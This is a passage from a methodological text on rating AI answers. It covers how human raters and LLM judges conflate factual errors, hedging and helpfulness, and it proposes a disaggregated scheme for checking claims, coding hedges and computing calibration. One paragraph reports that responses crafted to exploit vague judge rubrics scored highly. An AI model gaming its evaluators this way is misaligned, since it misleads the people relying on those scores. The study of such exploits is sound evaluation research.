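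Of the seven kinds of meaning-changing edit, the judges detected the removal of a hedge least often (21 per cent of the time). They detected a strengthened quantifier, such as "some" changed to "all", 44.5 per cent of the time. The low rate for hedges is compatible with the heavy penalties for hedging in the other two studies, because "I'm not entirely sure" at the start of an answer is easier to notice than a missing "may" in the middle of a sentence. A judge that reacts to obvious signs of doubt without comparing the wording with the evidence could mark down the first and miss the second.

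### Edits aimed at one scale

Edits can also show whether raters confuse separate criteria. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit to machine-written text, each meant to damage one quality. For example, spelling mistakes should lower the score for grammar, and a changed name should lower the score for agreement with the source. People checked the edits and their expected effects. A judge that understands the criteria should lower its scores only on those an edit affects, but the models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also lowered their scores on others.

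Applied to human ratings of the canal answers, such a test might give these changes in mean score (again invented, on scales from 1 to 5):

| Edit | Accuracy | Expressed doubt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 changed to 1859 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Hedge added | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.6 |

The doubt scale works as intended, but the accuracy scale fails because a hedge lowers accuracy scores more than a false date does. The helpfulness scores don't show whether that scale works, because helpfulness depends on both truth and hedging.

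In this test, the correlation between error and hedging is zero by design, because every date appears once plain and once hedged. Any effect of the hedge on accuracy scores must therefore come from the raters. Unlike the multitrait-multimethod test, this one doesn't need a second method of measuring the answers, because the researchers already know which are false and which are hedged.

### What people do with edited answers

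Most of these results concern models and are a poor guide to human ratings. Reward models can exaggerate the preferences they learn from. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15 per cent for list formatting. LLM judges chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and people about half the time. None of the edits added a factual error or a hedge, but models and people differed so much on vagueness that we can't assume they agree on hedging.

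The study also shows that controlled edits can change the conclusion about what people prefer. In ordinary preference data, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54 per cent of the time. In the edited pairs, the link between jargon and preference was lower, while the link for list formatting was much higher. Other differences between the responses may have distorted the ordinary data, or, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, editing a single feature may make people notice it more.

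EMBER included a test in which nine people each judged whether 100 answers were correct, using reference answers. Three people saw plain versions, three saw versions that expressed certainty and three saw versions that expressed doubt. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for both the plain and the certain versions, and 87.0 per cent for the doubtful ones. With 300 judgements per version, the difference between plain and doubtful answers is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so a small bias is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4o also had the reference answers when it acted as a judge, but expressions of doubt cut its accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent.

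This suggests that people can ignore a hedge when they are given the facts, as the weak version of the halo effect would predict. Raters who have to find the facts themselves may behave differently. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues had no reference answer. After allowing for the type of flaw, confident wording lowered their odds of reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. The flaws themselves had larger effects, with a missing step multiplying the odds by about 4 and a contradiction by about 13.

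Warren and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the full two-by-two design, because it crossed right and wrong answers with signs of high and low confidence. But some of those signs were labels or percentages outside the answer, and participants rated accuracy. None of these human experiments gives preference scores for all four kinds of answer, so we still don't know how people would rank a wrong answer with hedging against one without it.

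### What else an edit changes

An edit identifies the effect of a hedge only if it changes nothing else that matters to raters. Length is the easiest difference to control. Poelitz and colleagues kept their hedged messages within about two words of the unhedged descriptions, and Park and colleagues mostly swapped single words, such as "definitely" for "likely". Padding the plain answer to match the length of the hedged one is riskier. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but the editing model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after a filter removed these phrases, annotators could not agree well enough on whether extra detail changed a claim, and the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit.

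Language models write many of these edits, and they tend to change more than the researcher asked for. A model told to add a hedge might also tidy the grammar or drop a detail. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. For the canal answer, a model would first rewrite the plain original with a hedge, then rewrite the result without it. Researchers compare only the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so any general polish should cancel out. The method works best if the rewriter has the same side effects when adding a hedge as when removing one.

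People can also check the edits. Two annotators inspected Park and colleagues' flawed explanations and found that 95.8 per cent had the intended flaw and 3.3 per cent had an extra one. But checking doesn't guarantee natural wording. People reviewed EMBER's edits, yet in one of its examples, 5 seconds "is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A rater could mark this down for its odd wording rather than for the confidence it expresses. Doubt can sound just as odd when it is about something anyone can work out, such as the first prime number after 50.

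Players in the trivia game reacted very differently to different expressions of doubt, but Fein and colleagues used only one phrase. EMBER used 20 common expressions of doubt, each about as often as it appears in models' own answers, which gives a better estimate of the average effect of hedging.

False claims should be chosen with the same care. Many raters will miss a false date of 1859, but hardly any would miss 1523. The more obvious the false date, the more correctness will seem to affect ratings, even if the raters' standards stay the same. To learn how raters treat a model's real mistakes, researchers should use errors the model has made and write the corrected versions themselves.

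## What a disaggregated rating scheme needs

Edited answers reveal where raters go wrong, but researchers also need to measure the ordinary answers that people receive. A *disaggregated* scheme measures factual error, expressed uncertainty and helpfulness separately and combines them, if at all, only at the end. The scheme below joins parts that researchers have mostly tested one at a time:

| Step | Who does it | What they see | Result |
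|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Language model, with a person checking a sample | Whole answer | List of claims, each linked to its sentence |
| 2. Check truth | Trained checkers | Neutral wording of each claim, and sources | True, false or unverifiable |
| 3. Code hedging | A second group | Original wording with the fact masked | 0 (none), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong) |
| 4. Rate helpfulness | A third group | Whole answer and the user's need | Score |
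| 5. Compute calibration | Analyst | Results of steps 2 and 3 | Accuracy at each level of hedging |
| 6. Combine | Whoever has to decide | All the results | One number, with published weights |

Researchers can test whether the measures are distinct by building a multitrait-multimethod matrix from pilot data. They can also hide edited pairs among the real answers to check the raters as they work.

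### Split answers into claims

Suppose a model writes, "The Suez Canal probably opened in 1859. It links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea." Marks on the whole answer would record one error and one hedge, but not that the model hedged the false claim. Raters need to record that link to measure the model's calibration.

Smaller units may also help raters agree on correctness. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Agreement was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging by sentence also raised the correctness score of answers by doctors from 0.78 to 0.99 out of 1. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93.

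The doctors' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correct content. The physicians rating whole answers might also have marked them down for omissions, which don't show up when sentences are rated individually.

The higher agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors were rare. If two raters each mark 3 per cent of sentences as wrong at random, they agree on 94 per cent of sentences but almost never mark the same ones as wrong. Researchers should report how often a second rater confirms an error that the first one marked.

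Language models can split a response into claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two existing procedures. FActScore divides a text into statements with one piece of information each, but its extraction method works only for biographies. SAFE, which covers other subjects, extracts claims, replaces vague references such as "it", and drops claims irrelevant to the question. Critics argue that this last step also discards many checkable claims. A scheme that measures factual error should omit it, because a false claim is an error even when it is irrelevant to the question.

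Good methods for splitting an answer into separate claims rarely distort what it said. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the response. Another 13 could not be understood without their context. A claim like "It opened in 1869" would have this problem.

Missed claims are a bigger risk. *Peerify* (2026) uses a small model to split peer reviews into claims. Of the claims the model extracted, 88.9% were right (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.707, which implies that it found about 59% of all claims (its recall). Two stronger models had F1 scores of 0.895 and 0.915 but cost more to run.

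If the tool that splits answers into claims skips hedged sentences because they don't look like statements of fact, a cautious model will seem to make fewer errors than it does. To detect this, a person can list the claims in a sample of answers by hand and check whether the tool misses a larger share of the hedged claims than of the plain ones.

Splitting responses into smaller units also takes more work. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that the models it tested identified checkable content about equally well in whole sentences and in single facts, so it used sentences, which take less work. A reasonable compromise is to split only sentences that make more than one claim.

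Some evidence goes against splitting. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), two Claude models labelled answers from one dataset more accurately when they judged each answer whole than when they divided it into claims. All the whole-answer prompts asked about missing information, and the main claim-by-claim prompt did not. But another claim-by-claim prompt mentioned completeness and still did worse, so omissions may not explain the whole difference. This scheme puts completeness with helpfulness because a list of claims can't contain what an answer left out.

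### Check each claim against sources

A checker should see each claim as a neutral sentence, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", without the hedge, the user's question or the rest of the answer. This keeps confident wording from influencing the checker. The checker looks the claim up and records the passage that settled it, so that a second person can review the verdict.

Translation researchers use another method, *error-span marking*. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studies a framework in which professional translators highlight each faulty stretch of a translation and record its category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and whether it is major or minor. Software then converts the marks into a score using fixed weights. Because the translators never give a score, anyone can change the weights later without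 collecting new ratings.

Span marking would work for AI answers too, but annotators would have to read the full text, including its tone. They may also disagree about severity. Riley and colleagues suspect that translators often disagree about whether an error is minor or major. It is safer to have checkers decide only whether a claim is false, and to judge how serious the error is in the last step.

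Some claims cannot be checked. The LLM judge in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) can label a claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the claim's favour. That rule is cautious for filtering answers, but it would exaggerate factual error if used to measure it. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are supported, 12 are false, 10 are unverifiable and 8 are true but irrelevant. The rule would reject 30 claims, although only 12 are known to be false.

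Researchers can report a range instead. At least 12 per cent of these claims are false, and the figure rises to 22 per cent if every unverifiable claim is false too. If two systems' ranges overlap, the checks haven't shown which is more accurate. The share of unverifiable claims needs its own column in the results, because a model could otherwise lower its known error rate by making claims nobody can check.

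Checking is the most expensive step. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reported a cost of 7.50 US dollars per claim, so checking 200 claims would cost 1,500 dollars. Checking only a sample of an answer's sentences reduces the cost. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues needed 460 seconds to judge six sentences of an answer and 239 seconds to judge the answer as a whole. Ratings based on three sentences correlated at more than 0.8 with those based on six, and took about as long as judging the whole answer.

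Raters can estimate how often a system makes errors by checking a sample of its sentences, but a sample can't show that a particular answer has no errors. If one of an answer's eight sentences is false, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

The step is failing if checkers miss false claims that researchers have planted, or if two checkers rarely mark the same errors.

### Code hedging without revealing the truth

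The people who code hedging should see the original wording with the fact hidden, as in "I think it opened in [year], but I'm not certain." If they know the date is wrong, they may find the doubt wise and code it as stronger. Hiding the fact prevents this and takes little effort, though it becomes awkward when the claim is a long explanation.

Coders also need a rule for deciding which claims a hedge covers. In "It probably opened in 1869, after ten years of digging", the "probably" applies to the date but perhaps not to the ten years. Coders have to apply the same rule to every system.

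People read hedges very differently. Tao and colleagues collected five readings of confidence, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 sentences. For each intended level of confidence, they set a range of one standard deviation either side of the average reading from workers who reliably followed the instructions. If everyone had read the sentences as those workers did, roughly two thirds of all readings would have fallen within range. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 (26 per cent) did, and 1,622 sentences had three or more readings within range.

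Some of the 26 per cent must reflect carelessness rather than honest disagreement. But the screening would also have removed careful readers who took "probably" to mean 55 per cent when most took it to mean 75, so the remaining sentences make people appear to agree more than they do. A study that needs numerical confidence should therefore collect several readings of each phrase and report their spread.

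Software can do much of this work. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's readings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they simply asked it for a score. However, they tested both models on the screened sentences, where people agreed most.

Hedges are easier to find than to grade. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used a language model to extract hedges and checked 300 cases by hand. In those cases, the model had found every hedge, and 97 per cent of what it extracted was correct.

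Liu and Cohan's main results suggest that a very fine scale would add little for many models. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it. The ranking of Gemini 2.5 Flash's hedges by this average was similar across tasks, with a correlation of 0.86, but only 0.39 without the unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether these models hedged at all was more informative than which hedge they chose.

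The confidence behind a given hedge also varied between tasks, so calibration figures for history questions may not apply to medical ones, even for the same model.

A simple test for this step is to give coders the same hedge with the date unmasked, once as 1859 and once as 1869. If the codes differ, they are judging the date as well as the wording, and the masking needs to be thorough.

### Have other people judge helpfulness

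Raters need to see the whole answer to judge its helpfulness. In the physicians' study, agreement on relevance was 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for single sentences. Agreement on correctness was higher for single sentences.

They should also be different people from the fact checkers. In the Lasso study, people who had first looked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues call this effect *priming*, in which people take a list of errors as a guide to what matters.

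The same people had also supplied the error marks, so one person's general impression could have affected both the marks and the score, which may explain part of this closer match. Either explanation is a reason to separate the groups.

The ranking also differed when people had looked for errors. People who gave only scores put the model Falcon 40B ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. People who had looked for errors put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66, and had marked fewer irrelevant passages, repetitions and misrepresentations of the request in its responses than in Falcon's. Reference answers taken from the original datasets fell from third place to last. These margins are small, so chance may have played a part.

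Separate groups don't make helpfulness independent of truth, and they shouldn't. A wrong date really is useless to someone engraving a plaque. What matters is that researchers decide how truth enters the score, which they can do by asking for two ratings from different people:

- *Useful content.* Raters see the answer with its errors corrected and its hedges removed. This is the h in the scoring formula.
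- *Informed helpfulness.* Raters see the original answer together with the checkers' verdicts, and judge how well it would serve the user.

The plain 1859 answer might score 4.5 for useful content and 1 for informed helpfulness when the user is the engraver, but 4.5 for both when the user only wants to know the century. The gap between the two scores measures how much the errors and hedges reduce the answer's helpfulness to that user.

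Asking both questions doubles the number of ratings. The first question, which asks how helpful the answer would be with its errors corrected, also doesn't suit every answer. A wrong date is easy to replace, but correcting a long argument for a false conclusion would mean writing a different answer. For an answer like that, it makes sense to rate only informed helpfulness.

### Ask about one criterion at a time

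Within each group, raters may still have several qualities to judge, such as completeness and clarity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a formal reason to ask about them separately. When a judge compares two responses on K equally weighted criteria and gives one verdict, each criterion has only 1/K of the weight. The signal about each criterion falls to about 1/K² of its strength, because halving a difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. With three criteria, the signal is about a ninth as strong. This argument depends on judges being able to ignore the other criteria when asked about one, which the halo effect makes doubtful.

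Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them together, using three LLM judges on nine sets of texts that people had already labelled. Accuracy was about the same in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. Each method was more accurate in two of the remaining four. Judging criteria one at a time took almost five times as many requests, but for two of the judges it cost only about 1.8 times as much, because most of their cost came from the text they wrote about each criterion.

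These results give no general reason to expect more accurate ratings from judging one criterion at a time. But accuracy here means agreement with human labels. If people rated all the criteria on one form, their ratings on one criterion may have influenced the others, and a judge that also rates the criteria together would reproduce this halo effect. Ito and Kashima's crowdworkers did give more distinct ratings when they judged one criterion at a time, which is worth the extra cost in a scheme meant to keep properties separate.

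Separate questions help only if each covers a single quality. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with the vague instruction to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. The judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy is 30 days.

Roy and colleagues rewrote rating criteria, for instance by adding limits on what a judge should reward. Responses designed to exploit the wording then received high scores 36.0 per cent of the time, down from 46.4 per cent. Agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 before and 0.519 after), so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the improvement.

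*MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares AI-generated videos, has human raters judge one quality per task. Each task has separate instructions on what to focus on and what to ignore, and raters can answer "cannot judge". Coders rating hedging could likewise be told to ignore whether a date is plausible.

### Compute calibration afterwards

Once every claim has a verdict and a hedging code, an analyst can join the two. No rater ever has to decide whether a hedge was appropriate. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, of which 20 are false:

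| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claims | 88 (18 false) | 59 (4 false) |
| Hedged claims | 12 (2 false) | 41 (16 false) |
| **Errors among plain claims** | 20.5% | 6.8% |
| **True claims that are hedged** | 12.5% | 31.3% |

A and B have the same overall error rate, but a user who relies on unhedged statements will be wrong three times as often with A as with B. However, B also hedges nearly a third of its correct statements. The formula s = h − a·e − b·u would score A higher if useful content were equal, because both systems lose the same amount for errors and B loses more for hedging.

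To calculate the expected calibration error, the analyst also needs to know how much certainty readers infer from the wording. If they treat a plain claim as 95 per cent certain and a hedged one as 65 per cent, the error is 0.16 for A and 0.03 for B. If they treat a hedged claim as 80 per cent certain, the errors are 0.14 and 0.09. B is better calibrated in both cases, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on how readers interpret words like "probably".

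The table shows why a study should publish all four counts for each system. A reader with only the totals (20 errors each, and 12 or 41 hedges) could not tell whether B hedged mainly when it was wrong or as a general habit.

### Correct for missed errors separately by tone

A project that can't afford trained checkers may use crowdworkers' error marks and correct for the errors they miss. If p is the true error rate, d the share of false claims that raters detect, and f the share of true claims that they wrongly mark as false, then

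observed rate = d·p + f·(1 − p)

and so

p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose the raters saw the original wording and missed more errors in confident claims, as the crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment did:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 24% | 12% |
| False claims detected (d) | 20% | 50% |
| True claims wrongly marked (f) | 2% | 2% |
| **Observed error rate** | 6.3% | 7.8% |
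| **After one pooled correction** | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| **After separate corrections** | 24% | 12% |

Confident claims are false twice as often as hedged ones, but the raters report slightly fewer errors in them. With equal numbers of confident and hedged claims, the raters detect 30 per cent of all errors. A correction that uses this pooled figure gives the right average error rate, 18 per cent, but still makes hedged claims look less accurate than confident ones, because it applies the same formula to both observed rates and the higher one stays higher. Correcting each group with its own detection rate recovers the true error rates.

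*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the same two quantities, detection and false alarms, into estimates based on LLM judges. It has a version for judges whose performance varies across the data, which corrections by tone require.

The correction depends on d, which is hard to measure precisely. If raters detect 10 of 50 confident false claims, the 95 per cent interval for d runs from about 9 to 31 per cent, and the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 15 to 63 per cent. Trained checkers would also have to examine about 208 ordinary confident claims to find 50 false ones. Those checks alone would give an error rate of 24 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, which is much more precise than the corrected rate.

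Planting false claims in answers is cheaper than searching for existing ones, so it can make a correction affordable. But the detection rate d then describes the planted errors, which raters may find easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. When d is as low as 20 per cent, it is usually better to spend the money on trained checkers who examine a random sample.

### Decide how many ratings to collect

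The right number depends on whether the aim is to compare systems or to judge single answers. To compare systems with a budget of N ratings, researchers can rate N answers once each or fewer answers k times each. The variance of a system's average score is then

(k × variance between answers + variance between ratings of the same answer) ÷ N

This grows with k, so one rating per answer gives the most precise average. The formula assumes independent rating errors, but Riley and colleagues found the same in practice when they simulated repeated studies using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments. They measured how often a second study agreed with all the significant differences found in the first. Rating every document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

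The stability of the English-German results roughly doubled when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, compared with assigning translations to raters at random. A strict rater then marks down all the systems alike. With edited pairs, however, each rater should see only one version.

Even these expert raters often disagreed about how the systems ranked on a single document. The average correlation between two raters' rankings was 0.40 for a single English-German document and 0.69 over all the documents they shared. For English-Chinese, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.85. Ratings that are good enough to rank systems may be far too noisy to show which answer is false.

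Judging a single answer takes more people. To raise the reliability of an average from a (for one rater) to R, the number of raters needed is

k = R(1 − a) ÷ (a(1 − R))

If one crowdworker's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, it takes 16 workers to get an average with a reliability of 0.8. If one worker's reliability is 0.5, four are enough. The figure of 16 is close to an older finding, cited by Riley and colleagues, that crowd scores for translations need at least 15 ratings each. Adding raters doesn't correct errors they share, such as trusting a confident tone.

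Any scheme must have a second person rate some of the answers, because otherwise nobody can measure agreement between raters or use a Rasch model to adjust for their severity. A modest overlap, spread across all the raters, is enough to start with.

The scheme also needs enough claims. In the example of the two systems, error rates among plain claims differ by 13.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 24. This is just enough to show that B's plain claims are more reliable if the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With m claims per answer and a correlation of r between them, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. At five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, 100 claims provide about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval would include zero. Rating fewer claims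 from each of more answers would provide more information for the same amount of rating work.

### Combine last, with stated weights

Someone choosing between A and B needs one decision, and a table of separate measures doesn't make it. The decision depends on what errors and hedges cost the user. Suppose users look up every hedged claim, at a cost of 1 each, and so avoid any error in it. They accept plain claims, and each false one costs them w:

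cost of A = 18w + 12

cost of B = 4w + 41

If an unflagged error is no worse than a look-up (w = 1), A's weighted total is 30 and B's is 45, where lower is better. If it is ten times as bad (w = 10), A's total is 192 and B's is 81. The totals are equal when w is about 2.1, so B is better for anyone who considers an unflagged error worse than about two look-ups. People who disagree about w can use the same data, which would be impossible if each rater had already applied a private weight.

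A direct comparison may still be better for choosing an overall winner. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed a language model's responses to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for scores on detailed lists of criteria, and took less than half the time. Single judgements were much less reliable, with the lawyers' choices matching the intended order 67 per cent of the time and the criteria scores 54 per cent.

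This is a strong argument against assuming that a sum of criteria equals overall quality. It is less informative about finding false claims, because the responses differed in general quality and the lawyers' preferences didn't show why one was better. A project that only needs to rank legal memos could reasonably stop at pairwise choices, but a project that needs to know whether the winning memo cites a false precedent has to check the citations.

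A project with enough money can do both, with separate people making the pairwise choices. It can then regress those choices on the checked errors and coded hedges to estimate the weights people actually apply, and compare them with the stated weights. Unlike the Lasso study, this regression would not rely on crowdworkers to find the errors.
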